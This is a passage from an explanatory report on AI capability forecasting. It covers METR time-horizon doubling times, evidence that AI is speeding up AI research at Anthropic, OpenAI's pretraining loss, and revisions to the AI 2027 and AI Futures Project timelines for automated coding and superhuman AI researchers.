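His estimate relies heavily on his own trials and a few other demonstrations. He also found that AI agents often showed poor judgment about what to try or when a result was good enough, and that this judgment was improving more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. Time horizons could therefore grow superexponentially on easily checked programming tasks while the doubling time on a broader set of tasks stays about the same.

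### AI speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence for a self-reinforcing speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

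The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

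Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so outsiders can't check why METR gave AI so much of the credit. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The result surprised forecasters who already expected fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speedup by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

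RL is another possible explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic may have had the same boost from RL a year later. The frontier would then have sped up only once, with Anthropic replacing OpenAI as the leader. METR's redacted evidence might rule this out, but the public index doesn't.

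Part of Anthropic's gain may also have come from a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the index data fit a jump at the release of Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The unreleased models in METR's chart are evidence against a jump alone, because they continue to improve quickly after the jump.

If METR is right about the cause, the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers must be much larger than 2x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If the two contribute equally and compute growth doesn't change, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. In Cotra's simple model, research output rises with the square root of labor, so tripling output takes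 nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the required speed-up at 4x to 9x.

Cotra's model also implies that a fixed level of AI help won't sustain the faster pace. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so the help must keep growing to hold the new rate. She guesses that the help now has to be around 10x, and Anthropic staff informally report about 12x. Progress accelerates further if AI help grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and slows if the help levels off.

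A shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up already rules out the strongest versions of this objection, which imply that progress could not have accelerated this much. The shortage could matter later, especially if some algorithms only prove useful in much larger training runs.

METR's finding doesn't directly imply a shorter doubling time for public models. If their horizons had sped up as much as Anthropic's index, a four-month doubling time would have fallen to about two months. A 1.4x speedup, the estimate that includes other developers, would have reduced it to 2.9 months. METR's 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of the larger speedup, although a line fitted over a longer period would partly hide it. The index also includes unreleased models, and nobody has published a reliable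 way to convert index points to hours of human work.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predicted text after pretraining. It tested them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the piece of text that actually comes next, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. The typical value of p therefore rose about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

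The test set is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The steep fall may also have a cause other than AI doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall would be a catch-up that ends when OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power.

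Pretraining loss is a poor guide to the doubling time because it doesn't reflect RL, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5, or about six doublings. So if loss improves seven times as fast, time horizons won't necessarily grow seven times as fast.

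## What does each doubling time imply for timelines such as AI 2027?

If the best 50% time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to one work-month in about September 2027 and one work-year in autumn 2028. At METR's original rate of seven months, it would reach those lengths in mid-2028 and mid-2030. The dates come from a short formula, in which H is the target in hours and D is the doubling time:

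months needed = D × log2(H / 27)

A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. The 80% rows in the table assume that the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which would make the 80% horizon 5.4 hours now.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 7 months | At 4 months | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month, 50% success | 2.6 | Mid-2028 | October 2027 | September 2027 |
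| One work-year, 50% success | 6.2 | Mid-2030 | December 2028 | Autumn 2028 |
| One work-year, 80% success | 8.5 | Late 2031 | September 2029 | June 2029 |
| Three work-years, 80% success | 10.1 | Late 2032 | April 2030 | December 2029 |

The forecast dates depend as much on the required horizon as on the doubling time. If the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to seven, AI reaches a horizon of one work-year at 50% success 21 months later. If it stays at 3.6 months, the easiest and hardest targets in the table are 27 months apart. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon today is 13.5 hours rather than 27, every date is later by one doubling time.

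To turn a growth rate into a date for human-level AI, people therefore have to choose a target time horizon, even if they don't state it. *METR Time Horizons* took growth of 10x a year as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be about three years away. The record time horizon was then roughly five hours, and three years of growth at that rate would have raised it to about 5,000 hours, or two and a half work-years.

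### The curve in AI 2027

In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario starts from METR's rate since 2024, a doubling about every four months, and assumes that the doublings will keep getting shorter. On that assumption, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take skilled people years, with 80% reliability. AI 2027 treats this as roughly the level needed to automate coding.

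Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, which is 13 doublings short of a work-year. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a work-year in mid-2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, it reaches a work-year in early 2027.

AI 2027's timelines model gave substantial weight to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, the blogger titotal objected that little evidence supported such a curve, and that it reaches infinity at nearly the same date wherever it starts. For example, if the first doubling takes four months, the time horizon takes 30 months to grow from 15 minutes to a work-year. Starting from 15 seconds, a horizon 60 times shorter, adds less than five months. With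 a constant four-month doubling time, it would add almost two years.

titotal also noticed that a curve the authors had shared did not match their own model. One reader of tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that AI 2027's superexponential line showed a four-hour horizon at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon, measured that August, was 25 minutes.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledged that the graph contained an error. They calculated that 80% horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model at AI 2027's speed. The second result shows that the model was not far too fast in its first year. It is little evidence for or against titotal's main objection, because exponential and superexponential paths barely differ that early.

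They found that progress across all of AI 2027's quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was around $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly later, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

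### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The group replaced the timelines model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The group then moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. The table gives the median dates for the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

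| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Much of the April revision came from changes to the time-horizon estimates. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The project attributed the shorter estimates to METR's new task set and strong new models. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast date for an AC forward by about six months.

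Even so, a steady four-month doubling time would not produce a work-year horizon by mid-2028. The record 80% horizon in April was about 1.5 hours, and reaching a work-year from there takes 10.4 doublings, which would end in autumn 2029. Getting there a year or more sooner, by mid-2028, requires the doubling time to shrink, which is the assumption titotal had criticized.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stopped relying on time horizons alone (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They wrote that nobody knows which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an AC, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential. They now also estimate the date from AI companies' revenue and from "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes those companies' software engineers.

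They prefer to measure uplift, and in the simplest version they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August, a doubling of uplift minus one every five months, and an uplift of 20x for an AC. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

The target is less uncertain than a required time horizon, but the starting point is harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's April staff survey gave 4x, which may be too high. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2x gives a date of May 2029, and 4x gives September 2027.

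All three methods gave similar dates for an AC, which the forecasters found encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for each, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. Lifland's 80% range still ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### A simpler model without time horizons

METR's Thomas Kwa, lead author of the original time-horizon paper, had already stopped using time horizon as an input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter in the AI Futures Model, how superexponential the horizon trend is, can move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to settle that parameter.

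His model has eight parameters instead of 33. It tracks f, the share of AI research and development (R&D) tasks that AI can do. People spend all their time on the rest, so their work goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. If AI can do half the tasks, they work twice as fast. The share rises along an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / E)^v)

E is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Faster research then makes algorithms more efficient, though each further gain is harder to find.

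Kwa put f at 25–50% in January 2026 and 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. With 1/v in the middle of its range, going from automating half the tasks to automating 99% takes about 500,000 times as much effective compute. He assumed that computing power was growing 2.6x a year and efficiency 5x, or 13x together. At that rate, the increase takes about five years. His full simulation, in which growth in computing power slows after 2029, gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation.

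He deliberately made cautious assumptions, that AI never automates the last task and that its abilities do not grow superexponentially. He still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. AI could therefore automate most AI research within a decade without a very fast doubling time, though the doubling time strongly affects whether that happens in 2028 or 2032.

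### The November forecasts

On November 10, 2026, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters said that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Once SARs exist, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Lifland's August median for an AC, usually an earlier milestone, was January 2030.

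The time horizon had little to do with this change. METR published its 3.6-month doubling time ten days after the update, and compared with an assumption of four months, it would bring a target ten doublings away only four months closer. Lifland and colleagues named METR's assessment of Anthropic as their biggest reason. They derived a 1.7x speed-up from it, which put the world five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure, although it had been behind on most of the others.

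The group's simple projections extend other trends. One based on "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Another, based on the share of R&D tasks automated at Anthropic, gives late 2027, and a third, based on how much faster employees say AI makes them, gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7x speed-up, the median was February 2027. Adding a guess that the speed-up was only 1.2x in May made the forecast later, because it ruled out many of the runs with the fastest growth.

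If METR's assessment is right, it would also shorten Kwa's timeline by one or two years. Cotra's estimate that AI is making Anthropic's researchers 4 to 9 times as productive corresponds to an f of 75–89% in Kwa's formula. If effective compute kept growing 13x a year, f would reach 99% between late 2029 and late 2030. The same rough calculation from Kwa's January estimate gives autumn 2031.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks forecasters have updated too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings, but now considers computing power for experiments a likely cause of Anthropic's faster progress. He also argues that automating AI research may not lead straight to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, because AI companies would need data from other fields. The AI Futures Project put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35–65%. METR's assessment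 has no evidence on the step from automated AI research to such AI, so even a correct forecast for a SAR would not answer Tadepalli's second objection.

### From test tasks to real work

All of these dates are too early for practical purposes if AI does much worse at real work than on METR's tasks. Nathan Witkin noted in *Against the METR graph* that no model in METR's original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which most resembled real work. Those models are long out of date, but his other argument still applies: people with the right expertise might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's testers did, which would make the growth in horizons look steeper than it is.

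METR's November report included tasks that require more judgment. In one, AI models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both skills matter for research and are hard to train with reinforcement learning because no automatic check can tell good work from bad. METR (2026) reached a similar judgment after testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September. It considered the model a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI R&D.

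Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style 80% horizons and compared them with horizons based on how AI agents perform on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. He estimated that the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons on the original AI 2027 curve were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

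Naam also gives a larger ratio of 133 for OpenAI, based on a projected frontier horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That implies an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. But 26.7 hours looks much too high for an 80% horizon, because METR's 27 hours is for 50% success. The ratio of 33 is more credible, since multiplying it by 12 minutes gives a frontier horizon of 6.6 hours, close to the 5.4 hours assumed in the table of dates.

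The gap is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post on how its researchers use AI, estimated that agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October. That suggests a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of training-run checks but failing at 75% of the coding tasks for running models.

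Naam addresses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which could explain much of the difference between the two success levels. Suppose that 13% of the tasks researchers hand over can't be done, and that AI agents otherwise follow METR's usual curve. The 80% horizon would then be 12 times shorter than the 50% horizon, close to the ratio in OpenAI's data, instead of five times shorter. An 80% horizon is a poor measure of ability when success can't go much above 80% on tasks of any length.

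Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and Naam criticizes it for that.

Naam's more important claim for timelines is that the gap between METR's horizons and real-world ones is growing. A fixed gap would delay each milestone by a fixed number of doublings, but a growing gap means real-world horizons double more slowly than METR's. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain that, because it would shrink the horizon by the same factor in both months.

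OpenAI's success rates suggest faster growth. Agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. On METR's usual curve, that increase means the horizon grew about 3.4 times in seven months, or doubled every four months. This estimate is rough because researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. It gives some reason to think that METR's growth rate applies to real research even though METR's horizons do not.

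OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post in the series from September, said the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, whereas the 46% counts only tasks that agents completed unaided. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. If OpenAI's internal 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from two and a half hours, it will be about 66 hours by then, or roughly eight working days. It would reach a work-year in the second half of 2029, about a year later than the horizon on METR's tasks. At seven months per doubling, it would take until mid-2032.
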